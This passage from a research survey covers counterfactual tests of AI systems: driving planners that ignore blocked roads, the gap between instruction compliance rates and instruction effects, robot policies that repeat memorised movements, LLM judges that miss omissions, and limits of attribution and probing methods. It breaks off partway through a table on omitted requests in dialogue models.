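The clearest failures came on a set of routes where trucks, vans or hay bales completely blocked the road, and the models often kept driving. Poor vision can't explain this for PlanT 2.0, because the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects. Its score, which combines driving quality with the success rate, fell by 69.5%.

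In another set, a wall blocked the road, and the scores of the four best models fell from almost perfect to zero. Most of the walls had a picture of a road on them, which could fool a camera. But TransFuser++ failed too, even though it also uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light and would detect a flat wall. The hazards were generally avoidable, since a rule-based program with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes.

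Earlier closed-loop studies found similar weaknesses but give less detail about the cause. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a driving model trained on raw video that responded to moving obstacles but rarely braked hard or stopped completely, even for a stationary bus in the middle of the road. This is a qualitative observation from the simulations. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two planners, UniAD and VAD, scored lower when the surrounding cars drove aggressively, but the lower scores alone do not show whether the planners ignored those cars or reacted badly to them. *Safe2Drive* (2026) examines specific violations in scenes with roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians, because a high overall score can conceal these violations.

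### Whether the altered scene is valid

These tests all depend on knowing what the car should do in the altered scene. CausalDriveBench used language models to work out much of this. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the objects, and human reviewers then corrected 46% of the 3,189 scenes, most often by relabeling an object as a distractor. When two people classified objects independently, they agreed well on active objects and distractors (0.87 and 0.91 out of 1, corrected for chance) but less well on dormant ones (0.63). A later check of 365 questions found three wrong answers.

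Claude Opus 4.6 also generated the reference paths, choosing a position for every half-second while a program rejected collisions, departures from the lane and impossible movements. A final check removed 177 of the 1,177 paths. These checks show that a path is possible, but a human driver might have chosen a different one. One driver may stop a metre before a line and another five metres before it, and the difference counts as an error in the ADE. For many hazards, a fairer test would be whether the planned path meets a requirement, such as not touching the obstacle.

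When sensor data are edited, a model may also fail to brake for an inserted car because the insertion doesn't look like a car. Theocharous and Caesar report that their inserted road users were detectable in more than 95% of unobstructed views from 5 to 35 metres away. *Driving in Corner Case* ran its generated images through UniAD and compared what the planner perceived, which is more informative because UniAD was also one of the models under test. Cercola and colleagues largely avoided the problem by stopping a car that was already in the scene.

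The hazard also has to be avoidable, because a collision counts against a model only if a competent driver could have avoided it. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) turns safe scenes into dangerous ones by finding the road user whose caution prevents a collision and changing that road user's behaviour. For instance, a car that had waited at a junction now arrives at the same moment as the self-driving car. This method produced collisions in 22.7% of long simulations, against 12.3% for the best earlier method. These figures measure how dangerous the generated scenes are, not how often a driving model fails.

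Some researchers generate altered scenes with *driving world models*, which produce video of what a car's camera would see if the car followed a given path. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that these videos are not true counterfactuals. Suppose a recording shows a red car emerging from a side street, and a tester asks what the camera would have seen if the self-driving car had accelerated. The red car should still emerge. But the world model receives only the new path and the video from before the red car appeared, so nothing in its input indicates that one is coming.

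The world model samples from p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the video, H is the shared history and a′ is the new path. Answering the question requires p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺), where F⁺ is the rest of the recording. The two distributions differ whenever F⁺ contains an event that H does not reveal.

To measure the difference, Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, which let them rerun the same scripted scene with a different path for the car. They made 186 cases and scored each generated video by its similarity to two simulations, one with the event and one without it. A score of 1 means the video matches the simulation with the event, 0 means it matches the one without, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both. Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31, so their videos were closer to the simulation without the event. When the researchers transferred what the recording showed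 into the new camera view, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

Neither world model was trained on CARLA's images, which may have lowered their scores. The study changed only the car's own movement, over one second, while the other road users followed a script. Over a longer period, real road users would react to the car, so copying their recorded behaviour would be wrong.

The argument still matters for tests with hazards. If a tester uses a world model to compare braking with accelerating, the hazard may vanish from one of the videos. The two scenes then differ in more than the car's movement, and a driving model that continues in the video without the hazard is not making an error.

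CARLA avoids this problem because it can repeat a scene exactly, but its images come from a game engine. *LaWanle* leaves out CARLA benchmarks for that reason, and because models can overfit to the simulator's few scripted scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. Reconstructed recordings look more realistic but can contain visual errors, especially where the car leaves its original path. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 failed to avoid stationary obstacles in both kinds of simulation, so the failure is less likely to be due to the flaws of either one.

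## Changing and deleting instructions to language models and robots

A written instruction is part of a model's input, so a tester can change or delete it, just like a pedestrian or a traffic light. Many tests of instruction following only measure the *compliance rate*, which is how often the model's output complies with the instruction. That rate doesn't show whether the instruction had any effect on the output.

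Suppose a developer tells a model to keep its answers under 200 words, and 82% of them are. If 80% were already that short before anybody asked, compliance is 82% but the effect of the instruction is only two points:

effect = c_with − c_without

Here c_with is the compliance rate with the instruction, and c_without is the share of outputs that happen to comply without it.

Because c_without can't be negative, the compliance rate is an upper limit on how much the instruction helped. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines how well coding agents, language models that write and edit software, follow the instructions that developers leave in a project's files. Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Across the code changes where each instruction applied, the agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. The instructions that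 they never followed didn't raise compliance. Those that they always followed may have worked perfectly or done nothing, because an agent told to write tests for new code might have written them anyway.

The compliance rate can also miss an effect. If the instruction shortens a typical answer from 190 words to 120, compliance hardly changes even though the model has responded strongly. The tester should therefore record answer lengths as well.

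A better test runs each task with four versions of the prompt:

| Version of the prompt | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| With the instruction | How often the output complies |
| Without the instruction | How often the output would comply anyway |
| With the opposite instruction | Whether the output follows the meaning of the instruction |
| With the instruction in other words | How much the response depends on the wording |

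The opposite instruction is often the most informative. In the example, asking for short answers can raise compliance by at most 20 percentage points, because 80% of the answers are short already. Asking for more than 200 words could raise it by 80 points.

Deleting an instruction is easy, but a few runs prove little. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt told a model to calculate a number and report a smaller one. The model reported the correct number in all five runs, both with the request for a smaller one and after the researchers deleted it. Even after five failures to obey in five runs, the model's true rate of obeying could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, by the same formula that gives the 3/n rule.

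Deletion also shortens the prompt, which can change the output by itself. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested whether stray instructions in the records of earlier work were making coding agents fail. With four runs per case, deleting every line that looked like an instruction led to an average of 0.60 more successes per case. Deleting the same number of other lines at random led to 0.48 more, so most of the gain probably came from having less text. Replacing an instruction instead of deleting it can limit this problem. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) checks its test items partly by replacing an instruction with a sentence that calls it background information or an optional suggestion.

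### Language models that keep to the usual task

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) gave early evidence that models might not use their instructions. It tested over 30 different prompts on models trained with a few examples of a task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models often learned as fast with misleading or irrelevant prompts as with sensible ones. The labelled examples already showed the models what to do, which makes this result less surprising. The evidence was mixed for models trained to follow instructions and tested without examples.

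Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used opposite instructions on models from one family, Qwen3.5. They asked each model for the correct option in a multiple-choice question, then for an incorrect one. In other tasks they asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment, or for twice the answer to a maths problem. Their failure rate counts only questions that the model can solve:

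failure rate = P(ŷ_opposite = y | ŷ_usual = y)

Here y is the correct answer, and the two predictions ŷ are the model's answers under the opposite and usual instructions. Leaving out questions the model can't solve keeps a weak model from appearing to follow instructions whenever it gets a question wrong.

On a school reading test, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still gave the correct option for 95.7% of the questions it could solve, while the largest (27 billion) did so for 4.2%. Picking one of the four options at random would score 25%, so the small model almost completely ignored the change and the large one clearly used it. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 79.8% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest, and from 70.6% to 1.4%.

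Larger models did not always follow the changed instruction more reliably. On one set of maths problems, the largest model solved 97% under the usual instruction, but when instructed to double the answer, it failed to do so more often than the 9-billion-parameter model. A low failure rate on the maths task also doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, because any number except the original answer counts as a success, including a wrong one.

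People who write prompts can overestimate how much their changes matter. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants rewrote a default instruction, and the researchers compared the model's outputs on 20 new questions. With an ordinary interface, the rewrites changed an average of 3.25 outputs, and four participants' rewrites changed none. With a tool that helped people collect test cases as they wrote, the average was 4.25, not a significant difference. Some of these changes may be noise that any rewording would cause.

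The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine models to answer 100 questions in an exact number of words, between 5 and 12. They expressed the same rule in four ways:

| Wording of the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| A longer positive sentence | 48.2% |
| A positive sentence with the number at the end | 36.7% |
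| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

An answer written without the instruction would rarely have exactly eight words, so the instruction probably caused nearly all of this compliance. Even where compliance was lowest, the models plainly responded to the number, but not precisely enough. In a related comparison with eleven models, answers to the "avoid" wording missed the target by an average of 2.96 words, compared with 0.71 for the first wording.

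The wording also changes which model ranks first. With the wording "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth place, and 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order swapped places. A test that uses only one wording therefore measures both how well a model follows the rule and how well it handles that wording.

### More rules and longer conversations

Developers often give a model many rules at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules. The 36 kinds of rule included avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs and making every sentence longer than the last. A program checked each rule, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

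The average chance of meeting a given rule fell steadily as the number of rules, k, increased:

compliance per rule ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

When given eight rules, the models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. The chance of meeting every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, and at three or fewer for 12 of the others.

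Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly the product of the individual chances. But multiplying the average chances gives too low a figure. A model with a 41% chance of meeting each of eight independent rules would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, probably because it combines results from strong and weak models and from easy and hard rules.

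Many failures were near misses. For example, a 48-word text fails a rule that requires 50 words, although the model evidently used the rule. The rules for which compliance fell fastest were mostly ones that models often came close to meeting, such as keeping every word within a range of lengths. Asking a model to plan before writing did not help. Letting it correct its own text, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules it could follow by only one or two.

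Some rules seemed almost unaffected by the number of other rules. Averaged over all the tests, models avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time, avoided digits 83.4% of the time and included required words 80.1% of the time. But many texts would contain no digits even without a rule against them, and the same is true of most forbidden words. Similarly, one of Vasileva's examples asks for an essay on renewable energy that includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind", which many such essays would contain anyway. Running the same tasks without each rule would show how much of this apparent resilience comes from the instructions.

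The order of the rules may also matter. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 20 rules for business texts such as marketing emails, and put each rule at different positions in the list. Compliance varied with the type of rule, the number of rules and their position, and some models followed the first or last rules more often. Vasileva, however, found almost no effect of position.

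Instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation continues. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measured how an instruction that limits the form of a reply affects its length. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 915 characters on average without the instruction, 175 when the instruction was in the same message as the question, and 509 when it was one message earlier. Moving the instruction back one message therefore removed almost half its effect.

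In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in longer conversations, over 4,416 trials. Each model helped investigate a fault on a website. In its second turn, it read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

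Gamage has results for each rule from four models. The table shows compliance at turn 5 and at turn 25, in conversations without extra material:

| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Include the incident number | End with a set phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
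| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage concludes that models obey prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep meeting requirements. Mistral Large 3 fits this pattern well, but much of the evidence for it comes from the rule against bullet points. At turn 25, all four models obeyed the other prohibitions at least 87% of the time, except for Mistral on the rule against code blocks. Qwen 3.5 never reliably met the requirement to end with a set phrase.

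The rules also differ in how often a model would comply unasked. A long incident report usually has bullet points, so a model must depart from the usual format to obey the ban on them. It can easily avoid the word "however", which is also banned, even if the rule no longer affects its output. Gamage rated the rules by difficulty to allow for such differences, but a run without the rule file would measure them directly. Vasileva's results also count against the idea that models are generally worse at following prohibitions. When two rules contradicted each other, the models favoured a ban on digits over a requirement for numbers with a given sum, though they favoured including the word "telephone" over avoiding the letter "e".

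The fading may occur because the rule file has less influence as more text follows it, which is the explanation Gamage prefers, or because the models copy their own earlier replies. Each reply with the incident number is an example for the next one, and a reply with bullet points is an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that this experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

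With either cause, a monitoring system that checks only for required text can miss that the model has stopped obeying a prohibition. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before they lose their effect. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell below half after about 7 turns in Qwen 3.5 and 11 in Mistral Large 3. The experiment used only formatting rules, so it remains untested whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would lose its effect at the same rate.

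### Robots that repeat a familiar movement

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the instructions and objects in the simulated LIBERO tasks, on which leading vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with gibberish such as "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

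The paper gives only individual examples and does not report how often they occur. It is unclear what a robot should do with gibberish. Staying still seems safest, but a robot trained only on sensible instructions has never learned to do so. The robot may also be able to infer the task from the scene alone, as the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions mostly could.

Giving the robot a different instruction that it could carry out in the same scene is a better test, because the correct movement changes. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of such instructions. Regardless of the instruction, the models often repeated the movement they had learned for the scene or picked up an object that was common in training. In *LIBERO-PRO*, success also fell close to zero when Zhou and colleagues changed the task or moved the objects. The failures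 after moving an object point to a different fault, because the instruction was still correct but the robot reached for the old position.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) argues that robots do not simply ignore language. In its tests on the Goal part of LIBERO, where one scene allows several tasks, the robot used the instruction only to choose which memorised movement to repeat. Changing the instruction to name a new object could trigger the movement for another familiar task. Such a robot will pass a test that swaps one trained instruction for another, but fail when the instruction requires a new movement.

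The result of a test also depends on how the instruction is changed. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) changed LIBERO instructions in five ways for two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly to changed directions. They reacted little to rephrasing, which is desirable, but also little to an instruction that named an object not in the scene. A tester who tried only one of these changes could conclude that the models depend on language or that they ignore it, depending on the change.

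Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, separated the influence of the instruction from that of the image. They trained a model on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target" and "move downward to approach the target". In ordinary tests, each instruction comes with an image from its own recording, so a model could choose the right direction from the image alone. They therefore kept the instruction fixed and changed the image, using 100 cases for each condition:

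| Image | Movements in the instructed direction | Separation between opposite instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From the instruction's own recording | 98% | 2.35 |
| None | 63% | 1.03 |
| From the same scene, but not matched to the instruction | 66% | 1.13 |
| From a recording of the opposite movement | 35% | 1.03 |

The last column is the average distance between end points for different instructions, divided by the average distance for the same instruction. A value near 1 means the instruction had almost no effect on where the movement ended. Opposite instructions produced clearly different movements only with their original images.

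When the image conflicted with the instruction, the model moved in the wrong direction more often than the 50% expected by chance. But it didn't follow the image completely, because a model that did would have moved in the instructed direction only about 2% of the time. The 63% without an image is slightly better than chance, which could reflect a weak effect of the instruction or clues in the arm's starting position. A missing or mismatched image is also unlike anything in the training data, so some of the errors may come from the unusual input. Lin and colleagues tested one small model, which they trained themselves.

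They then trained models on 33,000 short movements with instructions but no images, before or alongside ordinary training. This raised success on real robot tasks by up to 45 percentage points over a model without such preparation. A higher success rate doesn't by itself show that a robot uses its instructions more. Repeating the test with the swapped images would check that directly.

Other researchers use the difference between a robot's behavior with and without an instruction to make it follow the instruction better. *When Vision Overrides Language* amplified the difference between the robot's usual action and the action it would choose without the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) amplified the instruction's signal inside a robot model, which raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 53.0% on instructions it had been failing. That model had registered the instruction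 but gave it too little weight, like the driving model that detected a stopped car but didn't brake.

### Judges that miss what is absent

A program can count words or look for bullet points, but it can't easily check whether a summary includes every important fact. Testers often give that job to a language model, called a *judge*. Judges are worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong, so they can give a high compliance score to a model that ignored an instruction to include something.

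In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify what is missing from a text. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of its reported lines that are really missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on software changes.

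Three of the models also looked for lines the researchers had inserted, and did far better, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so they stood out in a way that a missing line can't, which exaggerates the difference. In a further experiment, marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports the idea that gaps are hard to notice. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links each part of a text to other relevant parts, has nothing to link to when the text is missing.

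These models date from 2025, and today's may find missing lines more reliably. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the imbalance persists when the task requires understanding, not just comparing lines. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters noticed wrong entries 6 to 7 times as often as missing ones. A leading model noticed wrong entries only 1.4 to 1.5 times as often, but it reported missing entries about as often when the list was complete, so it was mostly just more willing to add entries.

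Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the doctor's notes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a version with one error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it was added or altered content. An LLM judge read the consultation transcript and scored each note.

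Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact. Chance is 50%, with ties counted as half. Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewing AI-written messages caught omissions about as often as other errors.

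Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes of every kind, including correct ones. Taking several votes and having a program rewrite the prompt didn't solve the problem either. What helped was turning the open question "Is anything missing?" into many specific ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second check removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by importance.
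3. A model decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A single long prompt that told the judge to do the same thing, with enough room to reason, also worked:

| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best ordinary judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
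| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts produced only about a third of the improvement in comparing pairs. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts into one score loses most of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. In one set of notes, the rule in step 4 caught 20.6% of omissions, while averaging caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

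Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts from transcripts, so it may favour a judge that works the same way. To find out whether it did, they gave a doctor ten notes on which the separate check and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which method had reached which verdict. The doctor agreed with the separate check every time, but ten notes is a small sample and the doctor was also one of the researchers.

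Even the better methods missed most omissions. They did worst when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, such as when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned. The separate check caught none of the 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught 4. Some readers might not count these as omissions, since the fact is still in the note.

A judge's mistakes also shrink the measured effect of an instruction. Suppose the judge flags a share d of outputs that break the rule and a share f of those that comply, and that both shares are the same with and without the instruction. Then

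measured effect = (d − f) × true effect

If an instruction to record allergies raised the share of notes that record them from 50% to 90%, the true effect would be 40 points. With the error rates in the table, the separate check would measure about 9 points, and the best ordinary judge giving a score would measure less than one.

Those error rates apply to a judge that doesn't know which fact might be missing. A tester who changes one instruction knows which fact to look for, so they can check whether each output records the patient's allergies. Before trusting a small effect, the tester should measure d and f by trying this check on notes that do and don't record the allergies.

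## What attribution methods and internal measurements add

An *attribution method* scores how much each feature of a single input contributes to the output. If a low score meant that the model ignores the feature, a tester could find missing dependencies without editing the input. Researchers do read scores this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

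In an invented example, a model rates a hospital patient's risk by adding points for breathing rate and points for blood sugar. Blood sugar adds nothing up to a level of 100, then one point for every further 10, up to a maximum of 10 points at 200. An attribution method compares the patient with a *baseline*, here two other patients. Their blood sugar levels are 90 and 210, which earn 0 and 10 points, or 5 on average. A new patient has a level of 150:

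| Feature | Patient's points | Baseline average | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Blood sugar | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | +6 |

Blood sugar scores zero even though the model would raise the predicted risk by 3 points if the patient's level rose to 180. For a patient with a level of 250, blood sugar would score +5, yet moving the level anywhere between 200 and 300 would not change the prediction. The tester wants to know what happens when the patient's own level changes, but the score measures how the patient differs from the baseline.

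### Why a score can be no better than a guess

The scores in the example have two properties. They are *complete*, which means that they add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here Φⱼ is the score of feature j. The scores are also *linear*, meaning that when a model's output is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. Two of the most popular methods have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

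A second model might give 5 points for every blood sugar level from 120 to 180 but still give 0 points at 90 and 10 at 210. The patient with a level of 150 again scores 5 − 5 = 0. The first model reacts to any change between 120 and 180 and the second reacts to none, but their scores are identical. Any rule for interpreting the scores will therefore lead to the same conclusion about both models, and that conclusion will be wrong for one of them.

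Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method, and for any two local behaviours that a tester wants to tell apart. The score depends partly on what the model does at the baseline, so changing the model there can produce any score without affecting its behaviour near the patient. It follows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of correctly identifying a model that reacts to the feature, and specificity is the probability of correctly identifying one that doesn't. Each is calculated for the model of its kind that is hardest to identify. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off between them than guessing.

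The theorem applies only if the feature can vary continuously around the input and the baseline includes values outside the range being tested. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the input itself, is reliable for very small changes. The theorem doesn't cover it because the gradient isn't a complete attribution method.

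This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores are misleading for real models. It also covers only the scores for one input, and scores from many inputs might reveal more. To check real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They moved each feature by up to 10% of its range, measured how much the output varied, and compared this with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

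A nonzero attribution score can be more useful than a zero score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* describes a common requirement that a feature with no effect on the model must score zero, so if a method meets this requirement, a nonzero score means the feature has some effect.

That 2025 paper calls the property "sensitivity", in a different sense from the one above. If a method has this property, a non-zero score proves that the feature matters for at least some inputs. To find missing dependencies, a tester needs a score of zero to prove that the feature has no effect, but the example shows that it doesn't prove this.

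When features are correlated, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Querying the model many times

Changing the feature and running the model again avoids the problem. Suppose that somewhere within a range of width δ, the feature changes the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, it must differ from the original over a stretch at least ε/L wide. A random value from the range lands in that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ), so the probability that n random values all miss it is at most

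(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This has the same form as the formula behind the 3/n rule. Bilodeau and colleagues state it with 2ε in place of ε, which holds if the largest change isn't close to either end of the range. If a 5% change in the feature can change the output by 1%, and L is 1, 11 queries are enough to detect the effect with over 90% probability. A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 queries by their calculation.

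The guarantee depends on knowing L, the limit on how fast the output can change. Without that limit, the model could respond only to one exact value that no query tests.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, show that a single counterfactual pair has a similar weakness. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the tester still considers possible. A nearby input with a different output is uninformative about smooth functions in general, but informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. SHAP scores are likewise uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Direct queries have an advantage because the tester can make many of them.

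### Three reasons for the same unchanged output

When a model's output stays the same after an edit that changes the correct answer, the cause may lie at different points inside the model, and two kinds of internal measurement help locate it. *Probing* trains a simple classifier to predict a feature from the model's internal activity. *Activation patching* runs the model on two versions of an input, copies the activity at one point from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes.

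| What happened to the feature | Probing | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent it | The probe can't recover it | No effect |
| The model represents it but doesn't use it | The probe recovers it | No effect |
| The model uses it, but something else outweighs it | The probe recovers it | The output shifts, perhaps too little to change the decision |

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet probes still recovered it with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for models trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the word representations the models started with. When these were random,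 probe accuracy fell to 60–63%.

The probe may also learn the feature from its own training examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes checking for this by comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task. It also describes experiments that remove the decoded information and test whether the model's performance drops.

### Robots that register a new instruction

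Two studies from October 2026 apply these measurements to robots that repeat familiar movements, a behaviour LIBERO-PRO illustrated with gibberish instructions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict how a scene will change, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

In the Object part of LIBERO, they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, such as milk instead of ketchup. The robot could see and reach both. Separately, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence and measured how often the robot still completed the original task:

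| Model | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object | Success on Object tasks, original → random sentence | Success on Goal tasks, original → random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 98.2% → 64.9% | 98.0% → 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 98.5% → 52.8% | 97.5% → 4.0% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 100% → 87.0% | 97.0% → 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 99.6% → 49.2% | 97.2% → 12.0% |

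With real robots, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

The claim that such models ignore language is too strong, because random sentences lowered success in every set of tasks, most of all in the Goal part, where one scene allows several tasks. But a random sentence is unlike anything in the training data and may disrupt even a robot that doesn't use the meaning of its instructions. Swapping the object names is a better test of whether the robots use meaning, and it showed that the named object rarely determined what they picked up.

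Probes identified the named object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but they read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words. The name was still present there, so the results don't show whether the name reached the part of the model that plans the movement.

Jiang and colleagues also converted activity from intermediate layers into movements, using each model's own output step. Naming a different object in the scene changed these movements, which is consistent with the name influencing the model but being outweighed by other signals. They analysed only one run per model and don't claim to have found the cause. The size of a change also doesn't show whether the movement shifted towards the new object.

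Their results also show that a model can depend on an input that has a low importance score. They estimated how much each part of the input contributes, through the model's attention mechanism, to the robot's movement. For π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, the instruction's share was only about 1.7%. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced the model's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%.

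In the other study, Wulff tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. Wulff patched activity into the part of each model that generates movements, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's error against the recorded movement changed. In GR00T N1.7, replacing an object's name with that of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. The model reacted to the new word but hardly to its meaning, much as language models sometimes react as strongly to a paraphrase as to a change in meaning.

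Most of these figures come from a shortcut called *attribution patching*. Exact patching needs a new run for every point in the model, so the shortcut estimates the effect from gradients:

effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · gradient of the error

Here *a* is the activity at the chosen point under each instruction. The estimates matched exact patching closely in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but hardly at all in π0.5 (r = 0.089). When a direction was reversed in π0.5's instruction, such as "left" changed to "right", the estimated effect was large and positive, but exact patching found a negative effect. The estimates were also too low in most of π0.5's layers, so a low estimate there is no evidence that the model ignores the instruction.

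Wulff also discusses work by Grant and colleagues, who concluded that such robots are effectively vision-only because visual activity alone restored nearly normal behaviour when the instruction was empty. The two findings are compatible because a familiar scene can be enough to complete the task even if a changed instruction still affects the movement. The patching study compares every movement with the original recording, so it shows that language influences the movement but not that the models use language correctly.

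### Requests that disappear from a conversation

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, sort failures by their internal signs. They studied eight language models that search a database for a user who states requirements over several turns. A model might, for example, search for a restaurant but leave out the price range. They examined each omission in two steps:

1. A probe reads the activity just before the search and estimates whether the model has registered that there is a requirement of this kind.
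2. The researchers supply the requirement's name, such as "price range", and compare the model's probability for the correct value with its probability for the strongest alternative.

They then tried to repair each search by adding only the name and letting the model fill in the value:

| Category | Internal signs | Omissions by Qwen-7B | Repaired, Qwen-7B | Repaired, Llama-8B |
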